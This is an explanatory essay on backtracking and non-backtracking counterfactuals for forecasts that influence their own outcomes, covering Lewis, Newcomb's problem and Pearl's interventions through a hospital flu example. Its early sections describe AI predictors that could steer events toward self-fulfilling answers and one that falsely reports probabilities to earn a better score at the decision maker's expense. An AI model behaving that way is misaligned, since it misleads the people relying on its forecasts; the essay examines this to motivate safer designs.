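# Backtracking and non-backtracking counterfactuals for a forecast that has no effect

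## Two ways to imagine that a forecast was never used

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a storm kept a ferry in port, and someone says, "If the ferry had sailed, the passengers would have reached the island by noon." The "if" part, called the antecedent, does not specify whether the storm still happens on the imagined day. On a non-backtracking reading, the past stays as it was and only the antecedent and its effects differ. A listener who reads the sentence this way imagines the ferry at sea in the same storm and doubts that anyone would have arrived by noon. On a backtracking reading, the past also differs, in a way that would have led to the antecedent. A listener who reads it this way imagines a calm day, since the ferry would only have sailed in calm weather, and agrees with the sentence.

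People who read a forecast may act on it and so change the outcome. For this reason, some designers of AI systems ask a predictor what would happen if nobody used its forecast. The answer can depend heavily on whether this counterfactual is read as backtracking or non-backtracking.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Economists studied this problem long before AI researchers did. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can cause itself to be wrong. Such a forecast is called self-defeating, while one that causes itself to be right is called self-fulfilling.

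*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised, self-defeating example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which any published forecast turns out wrong. A forecaster publishes the probability that many people will catch the virus, and policy makers impose social distancing whenever it exceeds one half. Cases are few with distancing and many without it, so a forecast of 90% leads to few cases and a forecast of 30% leads to many.

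Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives a self-fulfilling example in which a founder asks an AI predictor how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, which affects how much money they put in and how much effort everyone makes. If the predictor announces 10%, the chance of success becomes 10%, and if it announces 90%, the chance becomes 90%. Either answer would be accurate, but they would lead to very different outcomes for the company.

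In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, replied to Morgenstern. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), they argued that a forecaster can in principle find a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people have read it and reacted. Their proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies only if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The Covid-19 example has no self-consistent forecast because the policy jumps at one half, while the founder example has more than one.

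Both of these cases are made up. The preprint *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) provides experimental evidence that people adapt to predictions, from four online studies with 1,305 participants. In the main game, Box A always holds one dollar and Box B holds either three dollars or nothing. A player takes both boxes or only Box B. Before choosing, the player learns that an AI system has already predicted the choice, and that Box B holds the three dollars only if the AI predicted "Box B alone".

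In the fourth study, 201 people played this game for five rounds and saw the prediction and their payoff after each one. No AI made the predictions; the software gave 101 players the prediction "both boxes" in every round and the other 100 the prediction "Box B alone". In the "both boxes" group, the prediction matched 48.5% of choices in the first round and 69.3% in the fifth, while in the "Box B alone" group the percentage stayed roughly level.

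Naito and Shirado attribute the rise to players' belief that the AI could foresee their choices. A simpler mechanism may account for much of it. Because the AI always predicted "both boxes", Box B was always empty, so anyone who took Box B alone earned nothing in that round and could see why. Learning from payoffs would push such players towards taking both boxes, whatever they thought of the AI, and the study had no comparison group playing five rounds against a random device. There is some sign that belief also mattered. In the last round, 30.6% of these players still took Box B alone, twice the share (15.3%) that did so in an earlier one-round study when a random generator filled the box. On either explanation, accuracy rose only because the players changed their choices, though a developer who looked only at the accuracy figures would have concluded that the predictor was improving.

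### Why designers ask for a forecast without influence

This creates an awkward choice for the builder of an AI predictor. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues that the research organisation LawZero published in March 2026, warns that a predictor that ignores its own influence risks systematic error. If the predictor takes its influence into account, the overview adds, it may have an incentive to pick answers that make themselves come true. The founder's predictor could report 10% or 90% with equal accuracy, so the instruction "be accurate" doesn't stop it from choosing between her futures.

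Asking for a more detailed forecast only partly avoids the difficulty. In the Covid-19 case, as Boeken and colleagues point out, the forecaster can publish a conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it, which stays correct whichever policy follows. But the reader uses a conditional forecast to choose an action, and the predictor can influence that choice. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A decision maker hopes for a particular outcome, which has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned, under the chosen action, to whatever then happened, so scores are negative and a score nearer zero is better.

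- If the predictor reports honestly, the decision maker takes action 1, and the expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
- If the predictor reports 20% for action 1 and an honest 25% for action 2, the decision maker takes action 2, and the expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, or about −0.56.

The false report halves the decision maker's chances, but it earns the better score because an outcome with odds of 25 to 75 is easier to predict than a coin toss. Nobody has to train a system to behave this way on purpose. Hudson notes that the behavior could arise if the system searches possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or if competition between predictors eliminates those that score worse.

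A no-influence forecast describes what would happen if that same forecast had no effect on the world. It is meant to remove the predictor's incentive to steer events, since steering gains the predictor nothing if its score depends only on a world that its answer cannot affect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which describes the 2025 version of Scientist AI, the design that LawZero is developing, proposes asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the AI's output has no influence on reality, for instance because someone deletes it at once. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a world in which nobody ever sees the predictions.

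Heitzig objects to the whole idea because, once a person has asked the question and read the answer, the premise that nobody reads it is false and the forecast describes the wrong world. This objection is serious for the founder, since she wants to know how her company will do and everyone involved will have seen the number. It is less serious when the question concerns a danger. Someone who asks about a coming epidemic usually wants to know what will happen if nobody responds, so that they can respond. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about questions on future risks, where the useful prediction is one that people then prevent from coming true.

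Even a person who wants a no-influence forecast has to decide what else was true in the world where the forecast had none.

### The director and the flu forecast

In this example, a hospital director receives a flu forecast every winter that predicts how full the wards will be in the following weeks. She doesn't always read it, but when she does, she acts on it, for instance by postponing planned operations to free beds, and the wards end up less crowded than they would otherwise have been. She reads the forecast more often in severe seasons, because by the time it appears her staff are off sick and her colleagues are talking about flu. Severe seasons also fill the wards. Pharmacies in the city also order more flu medicine in severe seasons, before the forecast appears. We assume that the size of these orders doesn't affect the wards.

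This winter's season was severe. The director read the forecast and postponed the operations. What would the season have been like if she had not read it?

One answer is that the winter was just as severe. The virus had been spreading for weeks before she received the forecast, so whether she read it could make no difference to that. Without the freed beds, the wards would have been more crowded. The hospital's board would reason this way if it wanted to know whether the forecast was worth paying for. A board member might naturally say, "If she hadn't read it, we would have had patients in the corridors." It would sound odd for a colleague to reply that without the forecast the winter would have been mild.

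The director's deputy, who has worked with her for years, might answer the same question by saying, "If she hadn't read it, there can't have been much flu about. She always reads it in a bad year." This answer also sounds ordinary. He is reasoning from her behaviour to its likely cause, much as a doctor reasons from a symptom to an illness, and doesn't mean that forecasts cause flu. In the winter he imagines, the director frees no beds, but fewer patients need them, and the wards may well be quieter than they really were.

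The board member reads the question as a non-backtracking counterfactual, and the deputy reads it as a backtracking one. They agree about every fact of the actual winter and about how flu, the director and the wards affect one another, but they disagree about which of these facts to keep in the imagined winter.

On the board member's interpretation, the pharmacies' orders stay high, because the pharmacies placed them before the forecast appeared and her not reading it came too late to affect them. On the deputy's interpretation, the orders were probably lower, because the mild season that explains why the forecast went unread would also have reduced them. Someone judging the imagined season from these orders would therefore have different evidence in each version.

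Under the deputy's interpretation, an unread forecast makes a mild season more likely but not certain. In some severe winters the director misses the forecast for reasons unrelated to flu, such as being on holiday or the message landing in the wrong folder. The more reliably she reads the forecast in bad years, the more strongly an unread forecast suggests a mild season. The board member instead needs an explanation for the unread forecast that leaves everything earlier unchanged, such as a message lost by pure accident. The philosopher David Lewis went further and allowed a "small miracle", a tiny local breach of the laws of nature, while some AI designers have proposed a random device that deletes the forecast.

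The two readings give different answers in this story because the severity of the season is a common cause of the outcome being forecast and of the director's decision whether to use the forecast. If she decided each year by tossing a coin, the deputy could infer nothing about the season from the forecast going unread, and he and the board member would give the same answer.

A common cause can also make correlation differ from causation. Two things are correlated when learning about one changes what a person should expect of the other. One thing causes another when changing the first, while leaving everything before it the same, would change the second. The pharmacies' orders and the crowding of the wards are correlated because both rise in severe seasons, but cancelling the orders would not free any beds. The director's reading of the forecast makes the wards less crowded. Yet across many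 winters, the hospital's records may well show fuller wards in the years when she read it, because those were mostly severe seasons. An auditor who saw only the records could wrongly conclude that reading the forecast makes the wards more crowded.

A predictor that learned from the same records could make the same kind of mistake in the other direction. Asked how full the wards would be if the director did not read its forecast, it might find that most of the winters in which she did not read it were mild, and answer that the wards would be fairly quiet. That could accurately describe the winters in which she ignores the forecast. But she is most likely to read it in a severe winter, when she has to decide whether to postpone operations, and a forecast of quiet wards would give her no reason to postpone them.

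## Lewis's small miracles and the fixed past, 1973 to 1981

The board member kept the director's winter as it was until she would have opened the forecast, while the deputy imagined a different season. English grammar permits both readings. In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, the philosopher David Lewis gave a general theory of when counterfactual statements are true. In a 1979 paper, *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, he tried to explain why people usually reason as the board member does.

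Lewis's theory uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, each with a history from beginning to end. The actual world is one of them. On his analysis, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar overall to the actual world than any world with A but without C. To judge whether the passengers would have arrived by noon if the ferry had sailed, we look at the worlds most like ours in which it sails and check whether the passengers do.

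Whether a counterfactual is true then depends on what counts as similar, which Lewis deliberately left open. He thinks a speaker can correctly say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in Korea, or that he would have used catapults. The speaker can't correctly say both together, because different conversations call for different standards of similarity. The analysis therefore predicts very little about any particular counterfactual without a further account of which similarities matter, and how much.

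### Nixon and the button

Several philosophers thought that the analysis gave plainly wrong answers. Lewis quotes the objection from Kit Fine's review of his book. Most people would accept that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fails looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does. If similarity decides which counterfactuals are true, it seems that nothing much would have happened.

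In reply, Lewis imagines a history in which Nixon does not press the button and no holocaust ever occurs. The button works, the launch system is fully automatic, and nobody can stop an attack once it has begun. Lewis also assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic. Two worlds that always follow the same deterministic laws are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike for any stretch of time. So any world in which Nixon presses the button either has a different past from the actual one or contains an event that breaks the actual laws. Lewis calls such an event a miracle, meaning only that it violates the laws of another world, since no world can violate its own laws.

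He compares four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button.

In the late-miracle world, history matches ours in every detail until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, in violation of the actual laws of nature, and he presses it. Nothing else violates those laws, the missiles fly, and a nuclear holocaust follows.

In the no-miracle world, the actual laws hold without exception, so under determinism its past must differ from ours all the way back. Lewis sees no reason to expect the differences to be smaller further back, since small differences have so many chances to grow into large ones.

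The vanishing-signal world begins like the late-miracle world, but a second tiny miracle makes the signal disappear on its way from the button to the rockets, so there is no war. But Nixon's fingerprint is still on the button, the tape recorder has caught the click, the wire is slightly warm, and Nixon is trembling and has drunk more gin. From then on, the world closely resembles ours but does not match it exactly.

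In the cover-up world, the signal vanishes too, along with every trace of the press. Nixon's fingerprint disappears, the tape changes, the wire cools without warming its surroundings, and his memories change. Light that has already left the window no longer carries the image of his finger. Soon afterwards, this world comes to match ours perfectly and forever.

The late-miracle world is the one that most people have in mind when they say that there would have been a holocaust. Lewis therefore looked for standards of similarity that would make it the closest, and arrived at four priorities, in this order:

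1. Avoid big, widespread, diverse violations of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, localised, simple violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity of particular fact, even in matters that concern us greatly.

| World | Violations of actual law | Exact match with actual history | Why it is or isn't the closest |
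|---|---|---|---|
| Late miracle | One small | Whole past until shortly before the press | Closest |
| No miracle | None | None at any time | Saving one small miracle costs the entire matching past |
| Vanishing signal | Two small | Whole past until shortly before the press | The extra miracle buys only approximate similarity |
| Cover-up | One small and one very large | Almost all of time | A very large miracle outweighs even a perfectly matching future |

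Lewis acknowledges that he chose these priorities to fit the verdict. In his view, we should use what we know about counterfactuals to find the right kind of similarity, rather than the other way around. This answers Fine, whose objection relied on offhand judgments of how alike two worlds are. It also limits the theory's use to the designer of a predictor, because the priorities describe, with some precision, a habit of keeping the past fixed, but don't show that a person who reasons like the deputy is making a mistake.

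Lewis also left the fourth priority unsettled. His analysis gives the right result in some examples only if approximate similarity has no weight, but a case from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser seems to require giving it some. Lewis wrote that he would like to know why the cases differ.

### Why the past stays fixed and the future does not

The four priorities don't distinguish past from future, so an hour of perfect match with our history counts as much after the button press as before it. Past and future differ in the size of the miracle that a match requires. A small miracle in a few neurons is enough to make a world diverge from actual history, but Lewis argues that nothing so small could bring it back to perfect match. That would take a separate miracle for each trace of the button press, including the fingerprint, the tape, the memories and the light, and together these make up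 one big miracle.

Lewis attributes this to what he calls an asymmetry of overdetermination. A set of conditions determines a fact if, given the laws, the conditions could not hold without it. Usually, only a few separate sets of earlier conditions each determine an event. Cases such as two bullets piercing a victim's heart at the same instant are uncommon, and even then the number is small. After an event, its traces spread quickly, and Lewis thinks it plausible that very many separate combinations of them each determine that the event took place. A miracle need only break the few links that led to Nixon's not pressing the button to leave our history, but it would have to break all the links from the traces back to the press to rejoin it. Lewis compares this with Karl Popper's observation that waves spread outward from a point but never close in on one from all sides, although the laws would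 equally allow it.

Lewis presents the asymmetry as a fact about worlds like ours, not a logical truth. In a world that contains a single atom, returning to actual history would take no larger a miracle than leaving it, so the past would be no more fixed than the future. He admits that he can't connect his asymmetry to the better-known one of entropy. Later critics disputed whether returning to our history takes a much larger miracle than leaving it.

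### The moments before the antecedent

Lewis could have reached the same verdict more simply by writing the fixed past into the definition. He considers such a rule for antecedents about a particular time. Under this rule, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in every world that matches ours exactly until shortly before that time, then differs no more than it must to make the antecedent true, and follows the actual laws afterwards.

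Lewis had two reasons for not making this rule his general theory. It does not cover suppositions that concern no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails". It also rules out time travel and precognition by definition, and he thought that a theory of conditionals should not decide whether those are possible. For everyday suppositions about a particular time, which include those about one unread forecast, he thought the rule worked as well as anyone could ask, and he meant his own theory to agree with it.

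The rule includes the words "until shortly before" to avoid abrupt jumps. Suppose a match lay still, a foot from the striking surface, right up to the time in question. If someone had struck it at exactly that time, with the entire earlier past unchanged, the match would have had to cover a foot in no time. Lewis therefore allows a short transition period in which the imagined history departs from the real one and leads smoothly into the antecedent. Nixon's extra neurons fire in this period.

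So the very recent past is not quite fixed. Since many transitions could lead to the same antecedent, Lewis hoped there would be no definite answer to how that past would have differed. If there were a definite answer, he would have had trouble explaining why the present does not cause the moments just before it.

### Jim, Jack and the two resolutions

Lewis accepted that people sometimes let the past vary. He borrowed an example from a 1959 article by P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, it seems Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after such a quarrel. If he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack, who is normally generous, would help him.

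Lewis thinks this reasoning can rightly persuade a listener, but not for long. When asked whether Jim loses anything through his pride, most people immediately return to the first answer and say he loses nothing, because Jack would refuse anyway.

Lewis explains the change by distinguishing two ways of resolving the vagueness in a counterfactual. On the standard resolution, which gives the non-backtracking reading, the past stays fixed, so if Jim asked, he would somehow have overcome his pride despite the quarrel. On a special resolution, which gives the backtracking reading, the past may differ, and an argument from effects back to causes can succeed. People adopt the special resolution when someone puts forward such an argument, because a cooperative listener tries to interpret speakers in a way that gives them a chance of being right. Once the conversation moves on, the standard resolution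 returns.

The wording is also a clue, because people who let the past vary tend to say that something "would have to have been" the case. Lewis mentions this partly to admit that he had used the phrase himself a few paragraphs earlier to lure his readers into the special resolution. The deputy's remark that there "can't have been much flu about" is similar.

Lewis's evidence that the fixed past is standard consists of examples like these and his own sense of what sounds right. This hardly mattered for his purposes, since he distinguished the special resolution only to set it aside. But someone who has to choose between the two readings can't settle the choice just because one is standard. Lewis holds that a backtracking counterfactual can be true in the right conversation, and the deputy's conversation may be one of those.

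### The miracle that loses the message

The four priorities apply directly to the director and her forecast. Suppose the forecast arrives one Monday morning. There are several ways she might not have read it.

Suppose that on Monday morning a stray electrical event in a mail server violates the actual laws and destroys the message in transit. The imagined winter matches the real one exactly until then, and the ordinary laws apply afterward. The director receives nothing, the operations go ahead, and the wards fill up.

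Suppose instead that the miracle takes place a week earlier. A few neurons fire differently in the director's brain, she accepts a conference invitation that she actually declined, and on Monday she is abroad and doesn't read her messages. This also needs only one small miracle, so the two worlds are equal in their violations of law. But the exact match with actual history ends a week sooner in the conference world, where the director spends that week packing, canceling meetings, taking a plane seat that someone else would have had, and leaving her deputy in charge. The lost-message world is therefore closer by Lewis's second priority.

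Lewis ranks worlds by how much law and history they preserve, and does not consider how probable the change would be. It therefore does not matter to his ranking that directors go to conferences more often than mail servers destroy messages in just this way. Probability matters most to the deputy, because he asks what usually explains an unread forecast.

The extra week could also affect the forecast. The season is just as severe in both worlds, but if the director is abroad, the deputy might decide on his own to postpone operations, or might open the forecast himself. A prediction of ward occupancy would then combine the effect of an unread forecast with the effect of an absent director. A later miracle has fewer such side effects. A miracle a few minutes later still, such as one that makes the director's eye pass over the message on a crowded screen, would be better for the same reason,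 but those few minutes are unlikely to make any difference to the wards.

The deputy's mild winter ranks much lower. Without any miracle, the past would have to differ all the way back. With a small miracle, the change must come months earlier; perhaps a traveller who carried the virus into the city in September misses a flight. Either way, at least a whole autumn no longer matches the actual world exactly, when losing a message on a Monday morning would have been enough.

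In the counterpart to the vanishing signal, the server destroys the message, and then a second small miracle leads a clerk to cancel the same operations by mistake. The wards end up about as full as they really were, so this winter resembles the actual one more than the winter with patients in the corridors does. That doesn't make it closer on Lewis's priorities, because the second miracle produces only approximate similarity. This matters for a no-influence forecast, because a predictor that simply looked for the imagined world whose outcome most resembled reality would tend to conclude that the forecast had made no difference.

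Lewis's priorities are less helpful about what happens after the message disappears. Suppose that two weeks later a bus crash unrelated to the forecast fills ten beds. The board would probably say that the imagined winter should include the crash. But the crash comes after the miracle, when the two histories no longer match exactly, and Lewis left open whether approximate similarity should count for anything. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later replaced the miracle with a direct change to one equation in a causal model, which gives a definite answer in such cases.

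### Horgan's case for letting the prediction vary

Some philosophers argue that the special resolution is the right one for a person making a decision in Newcomb's problem. William Newcomb of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Naito and Shirado's participants played a small-stakes version. In the original, the sure box holds $1,000, and the second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor with an excellent record forecast that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

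In *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, Craig (1987) calculates the average payoffs for a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If the chooser treats the contents of the second box as varying with the choice, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000.

The calculation changes if the contents stay the same whatever the chooser does. Let p be the probability that the million is already there. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for any p. Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended this second calculation in 1978. They weighted each outcome by the probability of a counterfactual of the form "if I did this, that would follow" (Dorst 2013, *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*). They argued that, since the money is either in the box or not before the choice,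 it would be there if the chooser took one box exactly when it would be there if the chooser took both.

Lewis agreed with Gibbard and Harper. In *Causal decision theory* (1981) he argued that Newcomb's problem shows that any theory of rational choice needs causal distinctions. His four priorities give the same result as their argument. Suppose that someone in fact takes only the second box and finds the million. In the closest world where this person takes both, a few neurons fire differently just before the choice. The prediction has already been made and the million is in the box, so the person leaves with $1,001,000 and the predictor is wrong. The predictor's excellent record is a regularity, not a law of nature, and preserving it is not one of the four priorities.

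Terence Horgan took the opposite view in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981). In Craig's account, Horgan uses Lewis's own distinction to argue that Newcomb's problem calls for the special resolution, and he puts the predictor's accuracy first. If a person actually took one box, the closest world in which they take both is then one in which the predictor foresaw this and left the second box empty. That world's past differs slightly from the actual past, but Horgan thinks this difference matters less than a failed prediction. On his reading, the person would have been far poorer had they taken both boxes.

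Horgan also gave a reason for preferring his standard of similarity. The chooser is almost certain that the predictor has got this choice right, and so almost certain that the actual world is not one in which the predictor errs. He argued that worlds in which the predictor errs are irrelevant to the decision, and that a standard that makes them the closest is the wrong one to use when choosing. He thought the other side could offer no comparable reason and could only restate the intuition that the money is already there.

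One of two objections came from Ellery Eells, who replied that the argument was circular. Horgan had said that the chooser can be sure of the predictor's accuracy independently of what the chooser does, and Eells thought this independence was itself a backtracking counterfactual. Horgan answered that he meant independence from the chooser's beliefs about which option they will take, which involves no counterfactual. He later called this act-independent knowledge. In *Against Newcomb*, thiagovscoelho (2025) quotes him defining it in terms of what the chooser knows without any evidence about which act they will perform.

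Isaac Levi objected that a predictor may be right in most of its predictions and still be wrong about most people who take only the second box. If 990 of 1,000 players take both boxes, and the predictor forecasts "both" for everyone except one of the ten who don't, more than 99% of its predictions are correct, yet nine of the ten people who take only the second box find it empty. Horgan accepted the point and added the condition that almost everyone who took only the second box has received the million. Craig thinks that Nozick's original version already included this condition.

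Those who kept the past fixed were willing to accept Horgan's description of how things would turn out. Lewis granted that people who take one box usually become millionaires and people who take both do not. Craig reports that Lewis answered the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" by saying that in this game the riches are reserved for the irrational. Gibbard and Harper compared the game to a story about King Solomon, which resembles the story of the director and the flu. Solomon learns that charisma is genetic, that charismatic kings rarely face revolts, and that kings without charisma are more likely to commit adultery. Refraining from adultery would be good news for him because it would be evidence that he is charismatic, but it would not make him charismatic. Gibbard and Harper therefore thought it irrational for him to refrain in order to get that evidence.

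Horgan later called the dispute a "hopeless stalemate". A person who takes both boxes can, without contradiction, refuse to look for any justification beyond the counterfactual that the money is already there. Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much, since the two sides disagree about how to read that counterfactual. Horgan eventually concluded, in a remark thiagovscoelho also quotes, that the puzzle is a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two genuine principles of rational choice conflict. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a collection of essays on the subject, only about 55% of the philosophers in a survey published in 2014 took a side, and about 60% of those would take both boxes.

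Horgan's argument applies most naturally to someone who doesn't yet know what is in the box. Craig considers a chooser who can see the million before choosing, with God as the predictor. He concludes that if this person took both boxes, the million they had seen would turn out to be a hallucination "or in some way unreal". This follows from holding the predictor's accuracy fixed instead of the past. Similarly, a predictor that followed the deputy's reading would have to set aside any evidence it already had about the season, such as records of the pharmacies' orders.

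## Interventions in causal models and what they let a forecast rely on, 1994 to 2009

Lewis's priorities rank the winters in which the forecast goes unread, but they don't give the probability that the wards overflow, which a predictor has to produce. Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) surveys a method that he and others had developed since the 1990s for calculating this probability. The method keeps the past fixed, as Lewis did, but changes one equation instead of assuming a small miracle.

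### The hospital as a set of equations

A causal model is a set of equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of its causes. Pearl traces the idea to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in the 1920s wrote the severity of a symptom as a multiple of the severity of the disease, plus a term for everything else that affects the symptom. Such an equation can be rearranged algebraically so that the disease seems to depend on the symptom. To rule out this reading, Wright drew an arrow from the disease to the symptom beside the equation. In Pearl's equations, too, the values on the right determine the variable on the left, but not the reverse.

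Wright's extra term is a background variable, an input whose causes are outside the model. In the equation for whether the director reads the forecast, it covers holidays, misfiled messages and every other influence except the season. Once every background variable has a value, the equations determine all the other variables. Probabilities are needed only because nobody knows all the background values.

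The method also assumes that the equations are autonomous, meaning that changing one leaves the others as they were. If an accident destroys the director's message, flu still fills beds and pharmacies still order medicine as before.

The hospital model has four variables, and all the numbers in it are invented.

- The season is severe with probability 0.5 and otherwise mild.
- The director reads the forecast with probability 0.9 in a severe season and 0.2 in a mild one.
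- The wards overflow with probability 0.8 if the season is severe and the forecast unread, 0.4 if it is severe and she reads it, 0.2 if it is mild and unread, and 0.1 if it is mild and she reads it.
- The pharmacies place large orders with probability 0.9 in a severe season and 0.1 in a mild one.

We assume that the background variables are independent, so the season is the only common cause in the model. Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of each of four kinds of winter.

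| Winter | Share of all winters | Chance of overflow | Share of all winters that have this kind and overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, read | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Severe, unread | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Mild, read | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mild, unread | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The last column adds up to 0.31, the chance of overflow as things stand. This is a good forecast for someone who wants to know what will happen given how the director usually behaves, but it is not a no-influence forecast, because she reads the forecast in 55% of winters and frees beds when she does.

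### Finding the forecast unread and making it unread

One way to remove the influence is conditioning, which means looking only at the cases where something is true, whatever made it true. The forecast goes unread in 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 of all winters. It goes unread and the wards overflow in 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 of all winters. The chance of overflow given that the forecast is unread is therefore 0.12 / 0.45, or about 0.27.

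A predictor that learned from the hospital's records would give 0.27 for a winter when the director doesn't read the forecast. This is lower than the 0.31 for all winters, even though an unread forecast frees no beds. It is lower because the director rarely fails to read the forecast in a bad year, so only one in nine of the winters when it goes unread is severe.

In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl (1994) distinguished conditioning on a variable from intervening on it. He wrote P(y | X = x) for the probability of y after someone observes that X equals x, and P(y | do(X = x)) for the probability of y when someone deliberately sets X to x. To calculate the effect of an intervention, we replace the equation for X with X = x and leave every other equation unchanged. X then no longer depends on its usual causes but still influences its effects.

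For the hospital, do(unread) deletes the equation that makes the director's reading depend on the season. It leaves the equation for the season unchanged, so half of all winters are still severe. The chance of overflow is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

The two calculations have almost the same form:

- conditioning: P(severe | unread) × 0.8 + P(mild | unread) × 0.2 = 0.11 × 0.8 + 0.89 × 0.2 = 0.27
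- intervention: P(severe) × 0.8 + P(mild) × 0.2 = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

Conditioning and intervening both use the overflow rates for unread winters, and differ only in the probability of a severe season. Under conditioning, an unread forecast is evidence about the season, but under an intervention it is not, because whoever destroys the message does so regardless of the season.

Balke and Pearl, in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, describe this as the problem of evaluating a policy that takes control of a variable that other variables used to influence. Whether the director reads the forecast is such a variable. Any policy that keeps the director from reading it breaks the link between reading and the season that produced the hospital's records.

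The same arithmetic explains the auditor's mistake. The wards overflow in 0.19 / 0.55, or 35%, of the winters in which the director reads the forecast, and in 27% of those in which she doesn't, so reading looks harmful in the records. But if she read it every winter, the wards would overflow in 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 of them, and if she never read it, in 0.50, so reading the forecast halves the risk.

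More records would not help the auditor. Suppose someone reversed the arrow between the season and the reading, claiming that the director's reading causes a severe season. With suitable probabilities, this model produces exactly the same table of winters. In it, preventing her from reading would make a severe season less likely, and do(unread) would give 0.27. We reject this model because we know the flu was spreading before the forecast arrived, which is causal knowledge rather than a statistic. Pearl argues more generally that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

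An experiment can replace some of that knowledge. Pearl notes that a controlled experiment with X assigned at random normally measures P(y | do(X = x)). If the hospital's mail server deleted the forecast whenever a coin landed heads, the deletions would be unrelated to the season, and the wards would overflow in about half of the winters with a deletion.

### Three steps for a winter that has already happened

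The board member and the deputy were discussing a particular winter, in which the director read the forecast. Her reading it is evidence about what that winter was like, and do(unread) alone does not take this into account. An experiment cannot settle every question of this kind either, because nobody can run the same winter twice, once with the forecast read and once without. Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps.

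1. Infer the background variables from what was observed. Pearl calls this step abduction.
2. Replace the equation for the antecedent with the supposed value.
3. Recompute everything else, using the changed equations and the inferred background variables.

An example from Pearl's book *Causality* shows the steps without probabilities. In their Imperial College London talk *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2023) set it out as four equations. A captain gives the signal if and only if the court has ordered an execution. Two riflemen, A and B, each shoot if and only if the captain signals. The prisoner dies if at least one of them shoots. In fact both shoot and the prisoner dies. The question is whether he would have died if A had not shot.

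The background variable is the court's decision. From the shots, we infer that the court ordered the execution. We then replace A's equation with "A does not shoot" and recompute. The court still gives the order and the captain still signals, so A disobeys, but B still shoots and the prisoner dies. On a backtracking reading, A holds fire because the court gave no order, and the prisoner lives.

For the hospital, the steps run as follows.

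First, the director's reading raises the probability that the season was severe from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82. Second, we replace the equation for reading with "unread". Third, we recompute the probability of overflow: 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.69.

In the first step, we use the fact that she read the forecast as evidence about the season. In the second step, we suppose instead that she did not read it. We keep what we learned about the season, because not reading the forecast could not have changed the season.

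The pharmacies' orders behave differently in each calculation, though no pharmacy takes any notice of the hospital director.

| Question | Severe season | Large pharmacy orders | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Conditioning on "unread" | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| do(unread) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She read it, but had she not | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Under do(unread), the probability of large orders is the same as with no intervention. It is 0.75 in the last row because large orders are that likely in a winter when the director reads the forecast, and supposing that she had not read it does not change them. Only conditioning moves the probability away from what it would really be, down to 0.19.

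In 45% of winters the forecast goes unread anyway, so the intervention changes nothing and the wards overflow with probability 0.27. In the other 55%, the intervention makes a difference, and the wards would overflow with probability 0.69. The average over all winters is 0.45 × 0.27 + 0.55 × 0.69, or 0.50. Conditioning gives 0.27, which is right for the winters in which the director ignores the forecast but 42 percentage points too low for the winters in which she reads it.

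Before the director has opened the message, a predictor with no information about the season should report 0.50. If it then receives information that she is certain to read the message this year because her staff are falling ill, that is evidence of a severe season, and it should report 0.69. Both numbers follow the non-backtracking reading, which still allows the predictor to use new evidence about the past.

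### When the outcome is known as well

In spring, the board will also know whether the wards overflowed. The first step must then include an inference about the wards' own background variable, and the probabilities above no longer determine the answer.

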